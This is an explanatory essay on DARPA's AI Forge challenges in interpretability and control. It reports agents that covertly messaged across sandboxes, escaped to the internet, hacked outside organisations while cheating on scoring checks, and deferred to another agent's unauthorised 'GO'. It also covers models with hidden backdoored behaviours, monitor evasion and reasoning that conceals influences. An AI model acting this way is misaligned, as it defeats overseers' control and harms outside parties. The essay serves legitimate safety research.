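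The committee also found that human behaviour and misaligned incentives often cause or sustain hard problems. A problem that has stayed on lists for decades may therefore need a change in liability or purchasing rules more than another research grant. The same could be true of an AI Forge challenge, for instance if researchers develop a good way to record where a model's components came from but suppliers decline to use it.

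Ten years between lists is too long for AI, but DARPA's six months may be too short to check whether the problems were well chosen, because the list may change twice before a team finishes its project. Anyone who wants to judge the choice of the first 15 challenges will have to keep the old list and return to it after the programme has stopped using it.

### A survey of 53 experts

A survey can produce the scores that DARPA's process lacks. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and asked specialists to rate them. They built the list from published overviews and refined it with about 15 experts. They invited 515 researchers, mostly people who had written important papers in these areas, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025.

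Respondents first chose the broad categories that they knew something about. For each area in those categories, they gave their agreement with two statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree":

- *Importance*: solving the area's core problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
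- *Tractability*: about $10 million of additional money over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues averaged the scores for each area and multiplied the two averages to get its "promise", with a maximum of 25. They left out areas with two or fewer ratings on either question. These five came top, with the number of ratings in brackets:

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
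|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Overseeing and monitoring agents built on language models | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
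| Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Six of the top ten areas concerned tests for dangerous abilities. IAPS's summary of the results, *Expert Survey*, shows that every area on interactions among agents was in the top 30.

The numbers in brackets show how few people rated each area, so the exact order deserves little weight. Three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it a 5. If one had answered 4, the average would have been 4.67 and the area would have come third. If that person had answered 3, it would have fallen below all the others in the table. Respondents rated about five areas each, an average of fewer than three ratings per area across the whole list. The result for monitoring agents, with nine ratings, is probably the most reliable of the five. O'Brien and colleagues call the sample modest and the coverage uneven, and advise readers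 to treat the results as directional.

Another difficulty is that the respondents mainly rated their own fields, and people who have spent years on a problem tend to think it matters. O'Brien and colleagues emphasize that 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one area as both important and tractable, with scores of 4 or more on both questions. This is unsurprising, because most specialists are likely to find something worth funding in the subjects they chose to rate.

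Eight areas scored high on importance but low on tractability, meaning how much $10 million could achieve in two years. Some were security engineering problems, such as protecting the supply chain, controlling access and running a model on hardware that keeps its data hidden even from the machine's owner. The others involved understanding models deeply, including the mechanisms behind their reasoning and ways to draw out the knowledge they contain. O'Brien and colleagues think these areas probably need larger programmes lasting several years.

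AI Forge has challenges on both supply chains and the internal causes of a model's behaviour, but it gives each of its first teams at most a year and $1.5 million. Several teams could work on parts of the same problem, and a later cycle could fund the next step, but if the survey's respondents are right, a single project is unlikely to do more than make a start on either problem.

Other experts may give different answers because they worry about different things. *AI and the Future of National Security* reports a survey of national security professionals that the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) ran between April and July 2026. Misuse of AI by adversaries was the most common choice, with 72 per cent of respondents placing it among the top three threats to the United States, and automated disinformation came second. The two surveys asked different questions, so their rankings can't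 be compared directly. But if a committee asked IST's respondents for research priorities, it might well hear more about hostile users than about predicting what larger models can do.

### How a formula changes the order

Even if everyone agrees on the scores, the order depends on what the funder does with them. Suppose a committee has three candidates, all taken from the border and battlefield examples. Problem A is to protect a model that keeps learning while an enemy feeds it misleading data. Problem B is to stop an agent from obeying instructions hidden in documents, and problem C is to stop it from misreading a rare dialect. The committee gives each problem 1 to 5 points for importance, tractability and neglectedness. The scores here are invented:

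| Problem | Importance | Tractability | Neglectedness | First two multiplied | All three multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: learning under attack | 5 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| B: hidden instructions | 4 | 4 | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| C: rare dialects | 3 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 36 |

The survey's formula multiplies importance by tractability, which ranks the problems B, C, A. When the committee also multiplies by neglectedness, the order becomes A, C, B, even though no one's assessment of any problem has changed.

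The better formula depends on the funder's purpose. An agency that needs protection from hidden instructions next year should care whether a solution will exist, whoever pays for it. It might rank the problems by importance alone and buy what companies have already developed. A research funder that wants to add to what others will do has good reason to include neglectedness, because companies are already working on B. The market-gap argument implies that AI Forge is the second kind of funder, but the sponsors have published no estimate of how neglected each challenge is.

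Multiplying the survey's tractability scores by a neglectedness score may count some of the neglect twice. The survey asked what *additional* money would achieve, so respondents may already have given lower scores to crowded fields, where another $10 million makes less difference. A committee could avoid this by asking separately how hard the problem is and how much work others are likely to do.

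Multiplication also makes the scores look more precise than they are. On a five-point scale, 4 means more than 2, but there is no reason to think it means exactly twice as much. If the committee used the numbers 0 to 4 for the same five answers, the three-way products would be 12 for A, 0 for B and 12 for C. A would lose its lead, and B would appear worthless only because the lowest answer was numbered 0.

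Small disagreements over scores can also change the ranking. If the committee lowered A's neglectedness from 4 to 3 on the original scale, A would score 30 and fall behind C. The budget can have an even larger effect. With $100 million instead of $10 million, the committee might raise A's tractability from 2 to 4. A would then lead with 20 points even if the formula left out neglectedness, so a small programme and a large one can sensibly choose different problems. Trying several reasonable scores and formulas, and noting which problems stay near the top, would teach the committee more than arguing over whether A deserves 40 points or 36.

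### What agreement can show

Marge calls the AI Forge list "consensus-driven", and DARPA says the program convened participants "to explore and reach consensus" on the core challenges. Companies and agencies know different things, and companies that sell models don't always want the same research as the agencies that buy them. So if both accepted that agents need better containment, the problem is probably real and recognisable to people who work with these systems. Their agreement may also make later cooperation easier, because nobody has to persuade the agencies that the problem exists.

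Agreeing on a list, though, is much easier than agreeing on a ranking, because with 15 places each participant can accept other people's problems in return for a place for their own. They would have to cut the list to three to find out how far they agreed. The eight companies may also share blind spots, since they build similar models and hire from the same small group of researchers. Their eight similar opinions are therefore weaker evidence than eight opinions reached independently.

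Outsiders can learn even less about the missing problems from agreement. Participants may have judged the accidental failures of groups of agents less serious, run out of time to discuss them, or never raised them because the workshop started with three other headings. A published consensus looks the same in each case, and readers can't tell from it whether a participant was convinced or saw no point in objecting.

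The sponsors could learn more by asking participants to score the problems privately before and after the discussion. If the scores moved closer together, the sponsors could ask which arguments had changed people's minds. If the scores for a problem stayed far apart, the participants might disagree about a fact that a small study could settle. O'Brien and colleagues list the areas on which their respondents disagreed most. DARPA could do the same without naming anyone, which would show university teams where a good result might change an agency's position.

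## Interpretability: finding out why a system acted

The AI Forge list opens with AI interpretability, the science of making AI systems understandable to people. An explanation that satisfied a few specialists would arguably meet that definition, so DARPA sets a stricter aim it calls "operational interpretability". An explanation must suit the recipient's job, be verifiable, and be shown to help on benchmarks based on real missions.

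In the border example, the analyst might ask why the report on troops went into the routine tray to decide whether to recheck the rest of the morning's reports. The engineer might ask to find out what to repair, and the official who approved the system might ask to learn how often the mistake will recur. If the explanation is that the source had a poor record, the analyst can test that explanation by correcting the record and running the report again, but the engineer and the official would need to know more.

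Four of the thrust's five challenges are about explanations like these, and the fifth is about evaluating AI-produced science.

### From correlation to cause

Many interpretability methods identify a feature inside a model that was active when the model made a decision. DARPA objects that such findings are only correlations, since the model might have made the same decision without it. To support a causal claim, researchers have to change the feature, keep everything else the same, and see whether the decision changes.

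Gurnee and colleagues (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In one test, the model completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, although the word "spider" appeared in neither the sentence nor the answer. The question was whether the model had identified the animal as a spider before answering.

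A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, which researchers call an activation, and revises the list in one layer after another until it can predict the next word. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a tiny change to an activation in a middle layer would alter the activations in the last layer. They averaged the result over many positions in 1,000 texts, to remove effects peculiar to any one text:

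J = average of (∂h_final / ∂h_middle)

Here h_middle is the activation in the middle layer, h_final is an activation in the last layer at the same word or a later one, and J is a table of the average effects of the first on the second. The researchers multiplied an activation by J and then applied the model's usual final step for turning activations into words. This gave every word in the vocabulary a score for how strongly the activation disposed the model to output it, immediately or later. They call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical term for such a table.

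On the sentence about legs, "spider" scored high in the middle layers. This was only a correlation, because the model might have gone straight from "spins webs" to 8. The lens also gives each word a direction in the activation, so the researchers could test whether the model was using "spider" to reach its answer. They swapped the activation's values in the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest unchanged. If the values had been 3 for "spider" and 0.2 for "ant", for example, they would have become 0.2 and 3. The model's top answer changed from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant.

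The "spider" direction might also have contained a little of the answer "8", in which case the swap would have replaced the answer directly. To check, Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of the unstated concept with swaps of the answer across a set of such prompts. The concept swaps took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the layers, which fits a model that identifies the animal before it produces the number of legs.

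Another of their experiments shows how a correlation can mislead. They gave the model a passage in Spanish and asked it to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in that language, continue the passage, or check whether the passage switched languages. "Spanish" scored high in all four tasks. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model said the language was French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. The results were similar across eight passages.

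An auditor who knew only that "Spanish" was active might have explained all four answers the same way. But the model obviously uses a passage's language when continuing it, so it must also hold that information in a form the swap didn't reach. A swap that changes nothing therefore rules out one representation as the cause, but the model may still have used the same information in another form.

### Predicting failures from the inside

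DARPA's first challenge is to turn academic demonstrations of this kind into tools that let operators predict, explain and audit a model's behaviour on a mission. The tools would have to identify the mechanisms behind a decision and show how those mechanisms behave under stress and change during use.

The present methods are too uneven for that. On 50 prompts with an unstated middle step, swapping the concept produced the expected new answer in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues then made identical swaps in prompts that asked different things about the same word, such as a country's capital and its language. This worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or the lens may have the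 wrong directions for them, and the experiment can't show which.

These cases were also easy because the researchers knew which concept to look for, such as "spider". When a sorting agent misfiles a report, nobody knows in advance which concept to swap.

A solution would have to let engineers predict failures. They could look inside the sorting agent's model as it processes last month's reports, write down which kinds of new report it will misfile, and compare their predictions with the results. Someone who has seen only the agent's past mistakes should make predictions too, because if those are just as good, looking inside the model has added nothing.

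Some early signs suggest that the lens could add something. In a model trained to exploit biases in the system that graded it, the lens showed the words "reward" and "bias". In another, which was disposed to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". But the researchers already knew what was wrong with both models, which makes a list of words much easier to interpret.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test, in which the investigator had to find an unknown behaviour. They made 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and further training made it less likely to disclose that behaviour. The investigator, an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one extra tool before submitting ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was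 right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent. It was a black-box tool that used another model to write varied texts for the target to continue outside the usual conversation format. White-box tools helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models easiest to audit, but made almost no difference on models trained from demonstrations of the behaviour. One tool, which altered activations to make the model more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent.

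Some tools found useful evidence, but the agent failed to benefit because it neglected the tool, was distracted by irrelevant output, or didn't use the evidence to form a guess. A stronger agent or a human specialist might have done better. Three of the five white-box tools read activations from only 50 generic prompts, so they could easily miss a behaviour that appears only on one subject. The study came out five months before the Jacobian lens, although it included a simpler relative, the logit lens, which gave little benefit.

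Even so, the results are some evidence against the idea that auditors mainly need access to a model's internals. An agency with a limited budget has some reason to buy good black-box tests first.

### Tracing a failure from the outside

An agency that rents a model may have only black-box access to it. DARPA's second challenge is to determine how investigators with such access can isolate the cause of failures that emerge only after many steps, and support their conclusion with evidence that others can test.

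Suppose the sorting agent took 200 steps between Monday's wrong note and Friday's misfiled report. Investigators could delete one step at a time and replay the rest, which takes 200 replays. But if the agent wrote two notes and either was enough to misfile the report, deleting only one would change nothing, so this method would miss both. Testing every pair of steps would take another 19,900 replays. Investigators would also have to restore the archive to its state on Monday and repeat each replay several times, since an agent may act differently on identical inputs.

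If a single step caused the failure, investigators can find it much faster by deleting half of the remaining candidate steps each time, which takes about eight rounds. But an agent whose first hundred steps are missing may do something unrelated to the original failure. Gradual drift is even harder to trace, because each step may look acceptable and no deletion may make much difference.

DARPA wants tools that monitor a system continuously, detect failures that matter under the operator's rules and keep verifiable records. Researchers could test such a tool by planting a cause of failure in a long run and checking whether the tool finds it and correctly predicts what would happen without it. They should also include runs that failed for other reasons, because a tool that attributes every failure to somebody can't reliably assign accountability.

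The success of black-box tools in *AuditBench* is only modestly encouraging here, because its investigator could keep triggering the hidden behaviour with new prompts, while a failure that built up over a week may never happen again.

### Following an agent's goals and plans

Another challenge is to make an agent's goals, planning, use of tools and memory visible enough for an operator to trace a whole decision. DARPA hopes to go beyond an outside record by reconstructing the agent's internal state and showing how far ahead it is planning. When a monitor detects a deviation, the tools should propose testable explanations of where it began, perhaps by recognising the "fingerprint" of a common failure or linking the deviation to a stage of training. DARPA treats correcting the agent while it runs as a separate problem, in the category of control.

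Software can easily log an agent's searches and changes to its notes, but the agent's goals and plans are harder to record. An agent that sorts reports by importance and one that tries to keep the urgent tray short might produce identical logs until a busy day, when the second could leave urgent reports out of the tray.

Gurnee and colleagues found a plan on a very small scale. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model completed the couplet with a line ending in "coming fight", and "fight" already scored high at the start of that line. When they swapped it for "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the planned rhyme had also affected the word before it. An agent's plan for a week is unlikely to be in a single activation, because parts of it may be in a notes file or in the instructions the agent gives to other software.

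A convincing solution would distinguish the two sorting agents on a quiet day, when they make the same decisions, and predict which one will hold back urgent reports on a busy day.

### Does written reasoning reveal what drove the answer?

The easiest place to look for a plan is the chain of thought, the text that many models write before they answer or act. It is in ordinary language and takes little effort to read. Its value depends on whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what led to the answer.

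*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested this on 12 models with public weights. Each answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints that pointed to a particular answer. Some hints, for example, invited agreement with the user, and others put the answer in metadata. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and Young measured how often the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning in those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The average was 53.9 per cent for hints that invited agreement with the user. Training method and model family predicted the acknowledgement rate better than model size did.

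Someone who relied on the weakest model's reasoning would therefore miss the hint's influence in about six cases out of ten. The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on who or what decides whether a vague remark counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates that spanned 12.9 percentage points.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes a more basic objection, that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint might lead a model to reconsider one option and find a sound argument for it, and the written argument would then be true but incomplete. This is a fair defence against the charge that the reasoning is false. But if an enemy supplied the hint, the reasoning would leave out the fact that matters most to an operator.

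Researchers can also test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, added mistakes to the reasoning or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. The models relied heavily on the reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others. Larger, more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most tasks, but the study came before developers began training models to reason at length.

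Newer models aren't necessarily easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, reports that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra performed a task, and a second model, the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had changed its answer, which steps it had used to solve a mathematical problem, or whether it had cheated on a coding task. The monitor saw only Astra's reasoning, only its actions and final answer, or everything. The score combined the share of real cases the monitor caught with the share of innocent cases it cleared, so a monitor could not do well by flagging every case.

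When the monitor saw only the reasoning, it generally did worse on Astra than on Sol, mainly because Astra wrote less and sometimes almost nothing. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer pieces of reasoning. It remained in a test on destructive actions and in one on health questions that involved a patient's opinion. In the health test, the added influence shifted Astra's answers, while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

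When the monitor had only the actions and final answers, it did better on Astra than on Sol, partly because some of Astra's answers were more explicit about the influence. In Young's study, a keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. The best place to look evidently differs between models, so an agency would have to repeat such tests whenever it changed models.

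Astra could also sometimes evade monitors when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI stresses that its evidence of evasion comes largely from such tests, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. But OpenAI also says the results show a need for ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. DARPA makes a similar case for interpretability research.

Competition could make the problem worse. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, a design that passes activations through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more computation between written words. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and extending it until models' reasoning is completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide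 standard for readable reasoning. Although OpenAI does study the problem, the market-gap argument has some force here, because a company that keeps its models' reasoning readable may be at a disadvantage to competitors that don't.

### Explaining thousands of decisions

Specialists who study one model at a time can't explain every decision of a system that handles 1,000 reports a week. The remaining challenge DARPA identifies is to automate this work. DARPA asks for systems that produce explanations people can verify, tailor them to different users, and cover images, sound and other sensor data as well as text. These systems should also improve as models and missions change, without creating new ways to fail.

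A language model could easily write such explanations, but it writes fluently whether or not it is right. DARPA warns of "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that make people trust a system too much. A false explanation can be worse than none. An analyst who finds the troop report in the wrong tray, with no reason given, may well recheck the others. If a note wrongly attributes the error to the source's poor record, the analyst may correct the record and move on, while the real cause, a planted instruction, continues to affect other reports. DARPA cites no experiments on how people respond to such notes, so the size of the danger is uncertain.

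DARPA's reply is to verify explanations continuously. For example, software could automatically run the analyst's test of the source's record. At ten reruns for each explanation, the sorting system would need 10,000 extra runs a week, so an agency might check only a sample. If one explanation in ten were false, a random sample of 50 would include at least one false explanation more than 99 per cent of the time. If one in 100 were false, it would do so only about 40 per cent of the time. Sampling can therefore show that a tool is bad, but it is poor at catching rare false explanations, even very important ones. A second language model could read every note, but it might rate the same false explanations as plausible.

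To show that automated explanations help, researchers would have to measure people's decisions. They could give explanations to some analysts and not to others, make a few of the explanations false, and count how many misfiled reports each group finds. Asking the analysts whether they liked the explanations would be easier, but they would probably rate a fluent false one highly.

### How complete an explanation has to be

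Some doubt that anyone can give a full causal account of a large model, and the best current results support this doubt. Gurnee and colleagues call their lens imperfect. It reads only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of one, and its output for roughly the first third of the layers is mostly noise. What it can read accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in activations. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the research, compares what the lens can read to a deliberate plan, and the rest to the brain's unnoticed control of posture.

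A small share of the variation in a concept's representation can still strongly influence a model's answer. For 90 prompts with an unstated middle step, Gurnee and colleagues identified the concept's representation without using the lens, then split it into the part that the lens could read and the rest. The readable part held roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 28 per cent of trials, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers kept the concept from re-entering the readable part. For this kind of decision, an operator could learn much of what influences the answer from a small part of the model.

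Other decisions may not work this way. The misread dialect in the border example looks more like the automatic processing that continued in Spanish after the swap. A tool like the lens might reveal that an agent is trying to keep the urgent tray short, yet be no help with the dialect. Engineers would probably learn more about that problem by running more reports in the dialect.

DARPA's challenges don't require a complete explanation, and the Cycle 2 titles that GovSignals lists, "Predict Emerging Failure" and "Establish Causal Accountability", don't seem to either. A partial explanation can be good enough to act on if the method's developers have tested which kinds of failure it misses and tell the operator about them.

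## Control: keeping a system within what its operators intend

Once operators know why the sorting agent held back a report, they still need a way to stop it from doing so again. AI control, the next thrust on the AI Forge list, covers this problem. For DARPA, control means techniques for making systems "reliably execute human intent", including ways to specify goals, prevent unintended behaviour, correct a system quickly and keep overseeing systems as they become more capable. DARPA thinks present techniques don't keep up with the growth of models or the variety of their uses. It adds that models increasingly draw on live data that was not in their training data, and can behave unpredictably when that live data is conflicting or unexpected.

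### Control, command and refusal

Safety researchers also use "AI control" more narrowly, to mean safety measures that do not rely on the model being trustworthy. DARPA's definition covers both these measures and attempts to make the model itself more dependable.

Neither meaning of control specifies who should give the orders. In an opinion piece, GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, distinguishes a person "in the loop", who might do no more than click to approve, from one who is in command. A commander knows what they are delegating, limits it, notices when it changes, steps in before anything irreversible happens and can withdraw authority at once. Meeting several of these conditions requires the kind of technology DARPA wants to fund. But GARP points out that a dictatorship could meet them too, so an agency could have excellent control over a system and still use it unlawfully.

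The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer is mainly responsible for overseeing how the department uses AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's auditors. The department had counted 378 uses by February. The auditors found that the office had trouble with staffing and collaboration, which none of the 15 research challenges would help with. They recommended that the office define roles in the forum where officials discuss responsible AI, and how often the forum should meet.

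Control also differs from refusing harmful requests. A commercial chatbot may decline to discuss explosives with anyone, including a bomb disposal officer who has every right to ask. In DARPA's terms, that is a failure of control because the model doesn't do what its legitimate operator intends. A model that never refuses can also be out of control if it completes tasks in ways nobody wanted. In his slides, Marge similarly contrasts "brittle safety filters" that fail under stress with built-in mechanisms that "reliably yield control". Still, a willingness to refuse can help when a task goes wrong, as it did for some of OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

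### Two breaches in the summer of 2026

That month OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security weaknesses. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access, but the agents found a way to leave messages for one another, reached the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model running with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have.

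About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the unsanctioned message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Greenblatt was one of the outside investigators from two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. Another investigator, Cotra, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that 700 of the agents worked together on the attack. She had expected to find only a few. OpenAI asked the two organisations to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). By OpenAI's own account, however, its agents were still breaking into its internal network on 19 July.

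The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents already had the correct answer by cheating, but they had read that the scorer would also check how they found it, so they kept looking for a way to pass that check. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

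OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results, on its latest models intended for release. It also began building more isolated sandboxes and restricting internet access. It now requires automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or an evaluation.

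The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Reuters' *Claude AI hacked three companies during tests* (2026) reports that on 30 July Anthropic announced that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, with the earliest incidents in April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they had access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the test environments. O'Neill and Ghaffary report in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that neither Anthropic nor the three organisations had noticed the intrusions. Anthropic suspended all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July. It concluded that test environments increasingly need the same standard of security as other systems.

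Both cases illustrate the sandboxing challenge in DARPA's control thrust, though OpenAI's agents escaped a closed sandbox, while Anthropic's were in one that had been left open. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software around a model. OpenAI also blamed gaps in its safeguards, but it described its agents' behaviour as misaligned too, meaning that they pursued goals it had not set.

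### How an agent comes to pursue the wrong goal

DARPA says many AI failures are failures of intent, and it distinguishes two ways in which they arise.

*Goal misspecification* means that the reward or training objective doesn't capture what people wanted. OpenAI describes an agent in a boat-racing game that earned rewards for hitting targets along the course, so it hit the same few targets over and over and never finished the race. The agent that keeps the analyst's urgent tray short by withholding reports has the same kind of fault.

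*Goal misgeneralisation* can happen even when the reward is right. Suppose that every urgent report in the sorting agent's training data came from a military attaché. The agent could earn the full reward by learning to put attachés' reports in the urgent tray. It would then file a consul's report of massing troops as routine. In the more worrying cases, the agent remains capable and sorts thousands of reports quickly and consistently by the wrong rule, whereas DARPA describes misgeneralisation as a capability that fails in a new situation.

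The two faults need different repairs. A better scoring rule would get the boat to the finish line, but it would not help the sorting agent, which needs urgent reports from more kinds of sources. An agency that sees only the misbehaviour may not know which repair the system needs.

OpenAI's incident probably involved both misspecification and misgeneralisation. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly cheated in elaborate ways and received rewards for it, which is misspecification. OpenAI believes the secret messaging grew out of training that let agents work in teams. The agents had learned to collaborate, and they kept doing so where OpenAI had meant to isolate them. That would be misgeneralisation, but OpenAI reports no experiment that would confirm it.

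### Models that stop and ask

DARPA's first control challenge is to make the model itself recognise when to ask for help, since DARPA considers filters and other outside guardrails too brittle. Possible methods include further training, changes to the model's internal representations, and built-in estimates of uncertainty. Each would need tests that show whether the model actually defers.

A simple rule for the sorting agent would be to ask the analyst about a report before filing it as routine if

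p × L > c

where p is the probability that the report is urgent, L is the loss from missing an urgent report and c is the cost of a question. If a question costs the analyst one minute and a missed warning is as bad as losing 1,000 minutes, the agent should ask whenever p is above 0.1 per cent.

The rule depends on how accurately the agent estimates p. The agent that misread the rare dialect might put p at 0.01 per cent and file the report without asking. Engineers can check such estimates against old reports, but accurate estimates matter most for reports unlike the old ones. Checking also takes a lot of reading. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the reports the agent files without asking are urgent, someone would have to read about 3,000 of them, equal to three weeks of the analyst's entire intake, and find no urgent ones.

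It also matters whom an agent asks when it is unsure whether it has permission. One of OpenAI's agents hesitated before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" on the message board, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. In a sense it had stopped and deferred, as DARPA wants, but the agent it deferred to had no authority to approve anything. OpenAI is now building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

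Training also has to reward agents for stopping. If only solved tasks earn a reward, an agent gains nothing by reporting that a task is impossible, while continuing always leaves some chance of a reward. OpenAI says it is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

Some evidence suggests that models can improve at this. Claude Opus 4.7 saw evidence that its target was real, but reasoned that this must be part of the simulation and continued its attack. Anthropic's newer test model stopped when it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic but wants more testing, which is sensible with only three incidents to compare. Opus 4.7's mistake would be hard to prevent with better uncertainty estimates alone, because the model had found an explanation that fitted what Anthropic had told it.

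### A record of every component

A model that reliably defers to its operators may stop doing so after an update. DARPA's provenance challenge is to keep a verifiable record of an AI system from training to deployment, so that officials can find out what is running, which parts people wrote and which AI wrote, what has changed since the last version, and how the change affects the risk.

Some of the proposed tools are already used in ordinary software. To create a cryptographic signature, a developer uses a secret key to compute a code from a file. Anyone can then check who signed the file and whether it has changed since. A secure registry stores the approved versions. A reproducible training pipeline lets a second team repeat the training and compare the results.

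These tools establish where a component came from, which is of limited use if the component was bad from the start. Suppose an AI agent writes 5,000 artificial reports to train the sorting model, and none of the urgent ones mentions movements at night. Every signature would be valid, but the model would still learn to overlook troops gathering at night.

Another of DARPA's proposals, "diff testing", could catch some of these faults. Engineers run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the outputs. If the two versions sort 10,000 archived reports and disagree on 150, a person who spends 30 seconds on each can review the disagreements in 75 minutes. But the comparison doesn't show mistakes that both versions make, or how they handle kinds of report missing from the archive.

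The provenance record would be most valuable after someone discovers a fault. AI systems now help make other AI systems. In the Anthropic study of automated safety research, for example, one Claude model wrote training examples for another. If an agency learned that the artificial reports were flawed, it could use a good record to trace which models had trained on them, which software those models had written, and which offices were using it. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop at a Georgetown University research centre, describes a disagreement about the future of AI development. Some observers expect fully automated AI research that people struggle to understand and control, while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools. Provenance is useful in either case, because a flawed dataset can also spread through ordinary tools.

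Anthropic's incidents suggest that the record should cover the environment a model runs in as well as the model itself. The company could have known exactly which Claude version was running and how it was trained without knowing that the test environment had an internet connection.

### Limits on what an agent can do

DARPA bases its sandboxing challenge on the security principle of zero trust, and assumes that the agent inside the sandbox may not be trustworthy. The challenge is meant for automated scientists as well as agents that handle several classification levels. For instance, a chemistry agent might be allowed to simulate any reaction but need a person's approval before it starts laboratory equipment. According to GovSignals, Cycle 2 makes the control of autonomous research and experimentation a separate challenge.

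Another of the Cycle 2 control challenges is titled "Enforce Authorized Bounds". Permissions are harder to define than they look. In guidance for businesses, OpenAI points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do there. OpenAI's own agents had used login credentials they found exposed on the internet to get into Hugging Face, where they had no right to be.

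A person or a program then has to check that the agent stays within its bounds, which takes time. If an agent takes 10,000 actions and a person needs 30 seconds to approve each one, approving them all would take about 83 hours, or roughly two working weeks. If software picks out the riskiest 1 per cent and the person approves only those 100 actions, the job takes 50 minutes. This approach, which DARPA calls risk-tiered verification, leaves the other 9,900 actions to later checks.

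The 83 hours might not improve safety much. Asking a person to approve every step leads to fatigue and "reflexive clicking", according to Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model*. Cloudflare sells security services to businesses, so it has an interest in making this claim, but anyone who has repeatedly dismissed identical warnings will find it plausible.

The 50-minute version is risky because the software may sort the actions wrongly. If 50 of the 10,000 actions are dangerous and the software puts only 45 of them in the top tier, the other five go ahead without approval. The agency could have people approve the riskiest 10 per cent instead, which takes more than eight hours, but that helps only if the software rated the five as fairly risky. If it can't detect that kind of danger, it may have rated them among the safest.

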